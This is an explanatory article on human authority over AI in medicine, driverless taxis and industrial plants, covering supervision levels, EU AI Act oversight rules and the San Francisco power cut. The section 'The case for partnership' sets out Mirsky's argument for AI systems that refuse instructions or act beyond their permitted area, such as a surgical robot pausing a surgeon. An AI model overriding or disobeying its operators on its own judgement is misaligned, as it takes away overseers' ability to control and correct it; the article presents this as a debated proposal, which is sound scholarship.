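# Human authority over AI in medicine, vehicles and infrastructure

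## AI systems and their human supervisors in hospitals, vehicles and control rooms

Hospitals, transport companies and industrial plants use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a mistake can kill or disable someone, and they usually appoint people to supervise the AI. A supervisor may watch the system, check its output, overrule it or switch it off, but the system has no such powers over the supervisor. Some people object to this inequality and think that people and computers should work together as colleagues. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces that idea to a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider.

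Human supervision of AI varies considerably between workplaces, depending on what the software decides, what the supervisor can do about it, and how much time they have.

### A scan, a taxi and a distillation column

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists separately read each woman's X-ray images. If either sees something suspicious, they confer with a senior colleague and may call the woman back for more tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could choose whether to read each examination with AI software.

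The software sorts examinations but does not diagnose. In the group where at least one radiologist used it, it tagged 59% of examinations "normal" in the worklist. It rated far fewer as highly suspicious, and the radiologist did not see that rating at first. An alert marking the suspect region appeared only if the radiologist read the images and found nothing wrong. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts among 260,739 women and accepted slightly fewer than half. Of the women concerned, 204 turned out to have cancer. Radiologists could also disregard a "normal" tag, and 20 women whose scans carried one turned out to have cancer after radiologists sent them on for discussion.

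Radiologists who screen women for cancer are pressed for time because of the volume of images, not because cases are emergencies. Each reads hundreds of images a week, and only about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for scans with a software warning.

Software can influence how much human review a scan gets while leaving the diagnosis to radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which an AI score determined how many radiologists looked at each scan. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

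Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car's software sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones close. The worker looks at live video from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the worker can propose a lane or a whole path. The car keeps using its own sensors in the meantime, and its software can use or reject the answer.

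Waymo's remote assistance workers do not drive the cars or watch them between questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, which is the closest any of them come to driving. Waymo told Congress that they had never done so outside training.

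Remote workers who supervise cars have much less time to respond. They can help with a blocked lane, but they can't react in time when a child runs into the road. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American operations centre, and 250 milliseconds if the worker is abroad. Sending a question and receiving an answer therefore takes at least 0.3 seconds, not counting the worker's thinking time, and a car at 30 mph covers about four metres in that time.

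Self-driving software can reject a remote worker's advice, which is supposed to protect passengers and other road users from the worker's mistakes, but this safeguard has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal accident investigation of a Waymo car that relied on wrong information from a remote worker and drove past a school bus with its stop sign out. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their workers step in, so outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on remote workers.

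At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI adjusts two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The column produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Ordinary automatic controllers could not keep the column's liquid level steady when the weather changed, so operators used to set the valves by hand. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the AI, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that the AI ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022 and has since become a normal part of the plant's operation. By Yokogawa's own figures, the AI cut steam use by 40%.

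Operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI and return to conventional control at any time, and the plant also has its own safety instruments. During the 35 days, the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, which made them nervous, and several telephoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop it. They evidently had time to make a phone call, but Waymo's workers would not.

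### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A control loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and makes an adjustment, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A person makes the adjustments under manual control, but under supervisory control a computer runs the loop while the person sets its goals, receives its reports and occasionally intervenes.

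A laboratory system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1970s is a simple example of human supervision. An operator could program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it halfway round and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the program repeated the turn. The operator did not guide each turn but could press a stop button or take over the controls at any moment.

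The engineers behind this work had undersea vehicles in mind, for which murky water and slow signals made direct remote control difficult. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator's job changes with the degree of automation, and their report is the origin of a ten-level scale that researchers still use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it in a shorter form, which runs roughly as follows:

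1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
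10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single installation can operate at several levels. The German alert is a level 4 suggestion. The Swedish score, which sends a scan to one reader or two, is closer to level 7. At Yokkaichi the AI moved up the scale during the project. In an early phase, operators typed its valve settings into the control system themselves, and later the AI set the valves directly. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this variation by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

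Waymo's arrangement does not fit the scale well, because the levels describe a machine that advises a person or acts on a person's behalf. In a Waymo car, a remote worker advises the software, which makes the decisions. Level 9 is perhaps the closest match, because the worker usually learns of a difficulty only when the software sends a question.

Two looser phrases are more common in public debate, particularly about autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person does something, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself and the person can stop it. For example, the scans wait if a German radiologist leaves the desk, but the valves at Yokkaichi keep moving if the operator leaves. On the ten-level scale, the dividing line is between levels 5 and 6. Neither phrase describes how well the person does the job. Someone in the loop may approve whatever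 the machine produces, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Measuring errors

Judging a system or its supervisor requires a few simple measures, and figures close to those of the Swedish trial can illustrate them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, gives 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the trial's AI group. Gommers and colleagues add 1.55 per 1,000 that came to light between screenings, which makes about 8 in all. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, and wrongly raised suspicion in 1.5% of the women without cancer. For 10,000 women, in round numbers:

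| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious result | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Clear result | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. The detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the reader finds: 64 of 80, or 80%. A false alarm is a suspicious result for a healthy woman, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy women who get one: 149 of 9,920, or 1.5%. The error rate counts every wrong answer, missed cancers and false alarms together, and comes to 165 in 10,000, or 1.65%. (Screening studies also use "cancer detection rate" for the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, which is a different quantity.)

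The error rate can be very misleading when the base rate is low. A reader who declared every scan clear without looking would miss every cancer, yet would be wrong only 80 times in 10,000, which is half the error rate in the table.

A low base rate also means that most alarms are false, even with a careful reader. Of the 213 suspicious results in the table, 149 (70%) concern healthy women. The same arithmetic applies to a person checking a machine, where the rare condition is the machine's error. Suppose software errs in 8 of every 1,000 outputs, and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly objects to 1.5% of the correct outputs. About 70% of the supervisor's objections will be mistaken. If the software improves until it errs in 8 of every 10,000 outputs and the supervisor stays the same, the figure rises to 96%. How much this matters depends on the harm a mistaken objection does,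 which is small for a second look at a scan but can be serious for an emergency stop on a motorway.

### From advice to action

The question of who should have the last word is older than current AI, but two developments have made it pressing in late 2026.

AI in physical settings has moved from giving advice to taking action. In an early case, an AI system at Google's data centres began recommending cooling settings to operators in 2016. Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a version that controlled the cooling directly under the operators' supervision. Cooling Post reported that it took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and that a local control system verified each action before it took effect. Direct AI control has since spread to more dangerous plants. Control Global's *Aramco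 and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes AI that controls the core of a gas-treatment unit at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where operators now intervene manually less often.

On the roads, the change is in scale. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The company has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which relies on a report by the news site Semafor.

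AI now matches or beats its supervisors at some of the tasks they supervise. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI reading scans alone found 98% as many cancers as the standard pair of radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their German results as if no radiologist had read the scans that the software tagged "normal", which were more than half the total. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women was still 16.7% higher than in screening without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan, and 15% fewer women would have had to come back for tests. On those figures, having radiologists read the "normal" scans added very little. However, this scenario was calculated, not tested in a trial. The radiologists also chose when to use the software,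 and its maker, Vara, employed some of the researchers.

Tong finds a similar pattern outside medicine, where people and AI together tend to do worse than AI alone on tasks that call for a judgement or a decision. If so, a supervisor who can overrule the AI may sometimes make the outcome worse, and the case for human authority needs more support than an assumption that people know better.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as watching an AI system and intervening when its risks require it. Interventions in this sense include both correcting a single output and redesigning the whole system. Human authority over AI can be divided into monitoring, validation and halting authority. Monitoring authority is the right and the means to watch a system's operation and demand information about it. Validation authority is the right to approve or reject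 a system before use, or a single output before it takes effect. Engineers at Yokkaichi used validation authority before the AI controlled any valves. They tested the AI's control model on past and live plant data, then checked its connections to the alarms and safety systems, as a Yokogawa executive explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Halting authority is the right to stop a running system or restrict what it does. The operators who telephoned during those 35 days had the means to stop the AI but were unsure whether they were allowed to.

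## Unequal authority and equal partnership

Under asymmetric authority, people may monitor, check, overrule and halt an AI system, but the system has no matching powers over them. In an equal partnership, neither the person nor the AI has a standing right to the final decision. However, a person may have only one of these powers over a machine, and many researchers who call AI a teammate still want a person to decide.

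### The three powers

Monitoring authority includes a right to demand information, but that right is of little use without a way to enforce it. Senator Markey's office, for instance, could not make seven driverless-car companies reveal how often their remote workers step in. By contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission, to order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them.

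When a person has validation authority over a system's outputs, the system has to wait for that person to validate them. Halting authority applies to a system that is already running. A person may use it just to restrict the system, for instance by confining a fleet of driverless taxis to fewer streets. An override replaces the system's decision in a particular case. A plant operator who switches off the AI has halted it, while one who leaves it running but enters a different valve setting has overridden it.

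Each of these powers can exist without the other two. A hospital auditor who receives a monthly file of the software's results can monitor it but cannot block a result or switch anything off. A worker standing beside an industrial robot can press the emergency button without seeing the robot's records or having any say in whether the factory installs it. A clerk who confirms face-recognition matches before the police act on them has only validation authority. The clerk can reject a match but cannot turn off the cameras, and never sees the faces that the software failed to match.

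An organisation can also split the powers between different people, as the Yokkaichi plant did with its engineers and operators. This lets specialists do the testing, but the person at the stop button then depends on someone else's judgement of what the system can safely do.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Engineers who design machines for shared control distinguish authority from ability, control and responsibility. Authority is what someone is allowed to do. Ability is having the skill and resources, including enough time, to do the task. Control is actually influencing events at a given moment. Responsibility is a duty to see that the task goes well, and a person who has it can be blamed if the task goes badly.

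Ability, authority, control and responsibility can be divided very differently between partners, as they are between a horse and rider. The horse is stronger and faster, and in an emergency it may react before the rider has noticed any danger. The rider still has more authority over where they go. On a loose rein the horse also has most of the control, but the rider keeps most of the responsibility.

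As a rule of design, no one should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Suppose a company gives a remote worker the authority to stop a car when a child runs into the road. The signal delay alone is too long for the worker to stop the car in time, so the worker has the authority to prevent a collision but not the ability. The company might then blame the worker for a collision the worker could not have prevented.

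Designers sometimes break the rule deliberately. HAVEit, a European research project, built test vehicles that could do most of the driving themselves. The driver could switch between levels of automation, while the software could usually only suggest a switch. But in an emergency the software could take over, because a driver would react too slowly. The driver still had the right to take back control then, despite no longer being able to handle the situation. The designers accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the car.

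The HAVEit vehicles also illustrate the difference between authority to do a task and authority to reassign it. The software often had authority to steer, but the driver had authority to take the steering away from it. Under asymmetric authority, a machine may do nearly all the work as long as a person can reassign it.

Laws and company policies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. Control happens before or while a system runs, at the operational level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them or discourage new ones. The limits that engineers program into a car's fuel injection pump are control, even though the pump works too fast for any person to intervene. Appeals against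 automated decisions, liability for harm and reports of near misses are oversight.

The distinction matters because many promises of human oversight include no means of control. If software flags unusual behaviour in a power station and calls an engineer, the engineer can prevent an accident only with some control available at that moment, such as a switch that disconnects the faulty unit. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs control as well. A hospital that reviews its software's mistakes every month may learn a great deal from them, but the reviews come too late to help the patients already affected.

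Some cases can be described as either control or oversight. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line is part of the line's control system if the manager counts inspection as a stage of production, but provides oversight if the manager counts production and inspection as separate systems. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to managers but want them to record what the inspection is supposed to achieve and how.

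### Who may start, stop, overrule and restart

The following table compares three pure arrangements. The middle column shows one plausible version of equal partnership.

| Action | Full human authority | Equal partnership | Full machine authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The person decides | Both must agree | The AI decides |
| Stop | The person decides | Either may stop | The AI decides |
| Overrule | The person may overrule the AI | Neither may overrule the other | The AI may overrule the person |
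| Restart | The person decides | Both must agree | The AI decides |

A partnership could instead require both sides to agree before stopping a machine, but then an AI could keep it running against the wishes of everyone nearby. Letting either side stop the machine avoids this and works well enough where a pause does no harm, such as when a radiologist and a computer disagree about a scan.

Equal partnership works badly where stopping is dangerous. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop there, and a patient on a ventilator needs the next breath. If the partners disagree, someone has to decide, but by definition neither has the right to decide alone.

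Two people who work as equals can avoid this problem by relying on an authority outside the pair. The paired radiologists in the German screening programme take suspicious scans to a senior colleague, which requires time and a third person. Partners can also divide the work by subject, so that each makes the final decision on some questions, but someone else must then decide which questions belong to whom.

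Actual arrangements often combine the columns, because an AI can have authority over the person using it while remaining under the authority of the people who designed it. A Waymo car's software can reject a remote worker's advice, for example, but Waymo's staff decide what the software may reject and whether the car goes out at all.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes asymmetric authority a legal requirement for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable an overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

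- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

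Between them, these abilities cover monitoring, overriding and halting. Article 14 gives the AI no powers over the overseer in return.

Article 14 has much less on validation. It does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Article 14 also has no rule on who may restart a system after someone has stopped it.

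None of these requirements applies yet. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity and water supply;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

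The postponement is 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for the Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment.

These dates matter less for vehicles. Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, and for most purposes the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section. The laws for each sector are to adopt matching requirements later. The amendment moved machinery into the same section. It also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Even with this exemption, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

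The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A company could therefore have to show what happens when its energy-saving software fails before it knows whether it must provide a stop button.

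Article 14 describes what a system must allow an overseer to do, but it includes less about whether the overseer will succeed. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight is effective, and leaves standards bodies to work out what it requires. They also warn about jobs in which a person approves a decision that the computer has effectively already made. That person may, on paper, have every ability Article 14 lists but no real opportunity to use judgement.

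### What the overseer is there to do

An overseer's success is hard to judge without knowing what the job is. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines why lawmakers put people into automated decisions. The most familiar reason is correction. A person may fix an outright error, adjust a general recommendation to the situation, or counteract bias against a group. Another reason is resilience, where the person can take over or shut the system down in an emergency.

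Other roles have little to do with accuracy. A person may be there to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of someone affected by it, or to be accountable for the result. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles, and the same person can have several. The remaining four are to stand in for other people and their values, to slow the process down, to keep a job in human hands, and to help users deal with the system.

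These roles call for different powers. A backstop needs the authority to stop the system and enough practice to take over from it. Someone who must justify a decision to a patient needs information about how the software reached it, and a stop button is of little use for that. An official accountable for the outcome needs the right to change it, because otherwise the official takes the blame for a decision they had no power over.

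Progress in AI also affects the roles differently. If software becomes more accurate than the person who checks it, the case for having that person correct errors gets weaker. But a patient may still want a person to explain why the hospital has refused an operation, even if better software changes what the explanation should contain.

Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the training, the interface and the handover between them. They consider it a mistake to begin, as lawmakers often do, by asking what people and machines each do better and dividing the work accordingly. A person who is better than a computer at handling emergencies may still handle one badly after hours of watching a screen on which nothing happens.

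### The case for partnership

People who favour partnership doubt that a chain of command is the best way to combine human and machine abilities. In the 1960 paper that began this line of thought, Licklider hoped that people and computers would make decisions and control complex situations together, without depending rigidly on programs written in advance. He also hoped that people would think with a computer much as they do with a colleague whose skills complement their own.

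Licklider proposed an unequal division of labour, although Tong calls the partnership one of equals. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. Setting the goals and judging the results would give people most of the authority.

Researchers in human-AI teaming have taken the idea further. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that treating AI as a static tool wastes much of what it can do. AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, can learn from their colleagues and adapt as a task changes. A good team needs clear roles, but its members must also be able to exchange them when circumstances change. On this view, an organisation that fixes in advance who commands whom will respond badly to surprises. Lou and colleagues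 also think that people who do not accept AI as a real team member will use it too little, sometimes with harmful results.

The evidence for better performance is mixed. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports research from 2017 in which human-AI teams did as well as teams of human non-experts, but not as well as expert teams. Work from 2021 found that human-AI teams reacted more slowly than human teams to unforeseen events, where flexible roles should have helped most. Both findings predate current AI, so they are better evidence of the difficulty of teamwork than of what today's systems can do.

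A better argument for partnership starts with human error. An obedient machine carries out bad orders as faithfully as good ones. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the example of a guide dog, which learns to refuse when its blind handler tells it to walk into the path of a car. The dog is useful partly because it does not always obey. Mirsky wants AI systems to have a similar capacity, and describes five steps by which a guide robot could decide whether to follow an instruction:

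1. It keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety.
2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching a particular building.
3. It infers how the handler plans to get there.
4. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both the immediate wish and the standing goal.
5. If it finds a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses.

The third step lets the robot do more than stop in an emergency. A handler may ask for a left turn that is itself safe but leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely use. A robot that recognises the plan can suggest a different route before they reach the crossing, so the handler still gets to the building and the robot does not have to refuse a command at the kerb.

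Mirsky would allow machines with greater autonomy to intervene more forcefully, by taking action rather than only offering an opinion. For example, a surgical robot could pause a human surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, or a warehouse robot could leave its permitted area to carry explosives away from a fire.

Mirsky also argues that researchers should begin with cases in which the person and the machine fully share the same goals, and should define clearly where the machine may act on its own. A surgical robot may disobey the surgeon who uses it, but its human designers should keep "ultimate control", including over the thresholds at which it acts in an emergency.

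Letting an AI set aside instructions for a good reason also creates a security problem, because an attacker may persuade it that a good reason exists. Mirsky suggests another layer of safeguards to protect the mechanism for disobedience. The machine would have to be unable to disobey that layer, so even this argument for less obedient machines requires a rule that they always follow.

### The case for tools

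The opposing tradition also dates from the 1960s. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart described computers as one part of a system for increasing human abilities, along with language, methods and training. In this account, the computer is a tool that extends what a person can do, like a microscope, rather than a colleague.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known current defender of this position. Shneiderman (2022) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers make a mistake when they try to make useful machines resemble people. He prefers what he calls supertools, which greatly extend people's abilities and keep them in charge. He also rejects the assumption behind the ten-level scale that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate quantities, so a designer can aim for a high level of both.

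Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which automatically adjusts to the light and steadies the image, while the photographer decides what to photograph and can change the settings. Because the photographer is plainly the one taking the picture, it is also clear who is responsible for it.

The camera is a convenient example, however, because the photographer can usually take another picture. Combining high automation with high human control is much harder when a decision must be made before a person can notice the problem. A car's designers can let people control where it goes and in what weather it runs, but they cannot give a passenger meaningful control over how hard it brakes in the next half-second.

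Other critics focus on the effect of the word "teammate". Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Communications of the ACM in *Can AI Make the Team* that calling AI a partner wrongly treats it as human, and that only its answers matter. Some research supports the worry that a sociable manner can mislead people. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI decision support, including in healthcare, and describes a "fluency trap" in which people trust a system more without making better decisions. A confident, conversational machine could make overseers less likely to use the authority the law gives them.

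The philosopher Sven Nyholm took a position between the two camps in 2018. He accepted that people and robots can collaborate, and that a self-driving car in some sense acts. But he described a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage the robot's activity. A soldier who follows orders also acts without being the commander's equal. On Nyholm's account, calling a robot a collaborator describes the work without settling whether the robot and the people rank equally.

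The argument over terms has continued. In June 2025 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI described as a teammate, a support or a tool, observed that the word "teammate" had spread faster than the evidence about it.

### The captain and the first officer

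An airliner's cockpit is a useful test of both positions because its crew are clearly teammates with unequal authority. Under American law, the captain, as pilot in command, is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. The first officer, the second pilot, has a duty to speak up when something seems wrong.

The two pilots take turns flying, and the one who isn't flying monitors the instruments and assists. They hand over control with set phrases so that each knows who is flying. The first officer may fly for much of a flight, but the captain keeps the authority to decide who flies and may take over at any time. The captain usually has more experience but may not be the better pilot in a particular situation. The captain's authority does not depend on being the better pilot each time, which makes it useful when there is no time to argue about who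 is.

Relying on rank alone can be dangerous. In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators found that the captain had failed to respond properly to the low fuel and to the crew's remarks about it, and that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or failed to tell him.

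Airlines responded to accidents like this by training junior crew to state their concerns plainly and captains to listen, in programmes now known as crew resource management. The captain still made the final decision, and the first officer did not get an equal vote, but the captain was less free to ignore the crew.

This history is awkward for anyone who wants an AI that simply obeys, because a first officer who carried out every instruction and never objected would be a bad one. It is equally awkward for a strict version of equal partnership, because two captains with no way to settle a disagreement would be worse off than a captain and a first officer. It is less of a problem for Shneiderman's position than it may seem, because a tool can also warn people without being their colleague, as a smoke alarm does.

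The comparison between an AI and a first officer has limits. A first officer has trained to do the captain's whole job, may die in the same crash, and can lose a licence for a serious mistake. An AI may be much better than a person at one part of a task and unable to do another. Lou and colleagues add that AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, which makes it less clear who is responsible for a team's mistakes. These differences give people a reason to keep the final decision, but they do not make the AI's warnings less useful.

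Authority can pass to a subordinate under stated conditions without the two parties ever being equal. A first officer takes over the aircraft if the captain becomes incapacitated. Similarly, if the driver of a HAVEit vehicle did not respond to a request to take over, the car brought itself to a safe stop and waited. Automatic systems that have authority over a fully conscious pilot are a different and more controversial case.

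### An equal vote or an equal say

Most proposals for AI teammates resemble the cockpit more than a partnership of equals. Gao and colleagues write of a "horizontal partnership" in which people and AI exchange ideas and make decisions jointly. Yet they say that people should set the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions, and that even advanced AI agents should not have final authority. Lou and colleagues expect AI to flatten hierarchies by spreading expertise, but they accept that people may still control its tasks and objectives. Karen Panetta, an engineer at Tufts University who considers it essential for people to partner with AI, told Communications of the ACM that AI would not make decisions without people in the loop.

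These authors want AI to have something closer to an equal say. They want the system to be able to volunteer information, question an instruction and propose something better, and they want people to take its contributions seriously. This is compatible with unequal authority. The German screening software already has this kind of say, since it can alert the radiologist, who still makes the decision.

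Even giving an AI only a say takes up people's time and attention. Only about one in eleven of the German alerts led to the discovery of a cancer. That rate is worthwhile when an alert adds a minute or two of reading, but a surgeon interrupted eleven times for every real problem would probably soon stop paying attention to the system. Mirsky acknowledges that frequent or badly timed questions from a machine can be intrusive. Designers who want people to heed an AI therefore have to limit how often it interrupts them, and each limit means that it will not report some real dangers.

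Mirsky's proposal gives a machine more than a say in decisions, because a machine that can refuse an order can veto the person who gave it. How much authority this veto confers depends on what happens after the refusal. A guide robot that refuses to step off the kerb leaves its handler safely on the pavement, free to ask a passer-by for help or choose another route. But a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's stitching leaves a patient with an open wound, and if the surgeon cannot immediately overrule it, the robot has final authority until the pause ends.

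## The argument from unfamiliar conditions

A robot can pause an operation because of unexpected bleeding only if its designers thought of bleeding in advance. Designers cannot think of everything, and many people favour human authority over AI for that reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Safety-critical work brings situations that no designer foresaw.
2. AI is less reliable in those situations than in familiar ones.
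3. People are more reliable in them than AI is.
4. People should therefore have final authority.

The comparison between people and AI is the hardest part of the argument to establish. An AI system may do badly in an unfamiliar situation and still do better than its supervisor, who may find the situation just as unfamiliar.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) briefly describes how its driverless taxis behaved. In January Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service.

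Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

The first lights failed at about noon. By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and sent the cars to park or return to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

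Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for confirmation.

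Long delays can build up when requests arrive only slightly faster than workers can answer them. Suppose 70 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 145 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits more than two minutes to reach a worker. The 30 seconds and the 145 requests are invented, but 70 is roughly the number of workers Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet two months later.

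In its *Reply Comments*, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) describes a worse day than Waymo does. It reports that firefighters reached the substation at 2.20 p.m. and had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency acknowledges it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

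The designers had planned for a dark traffic light, but not for hundreds of cars meeting dark lights on the same evening and depending on the same few people. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses the term "requisite variety" for a system's capacity to deal with obstacles to its goals, including how often it can intervene. Waymo's remote workers could deal with any one of the junctions, but they could not intervene often enough to deal with all of them at once.

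Some of the jams were also hard for remote workers to clear. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

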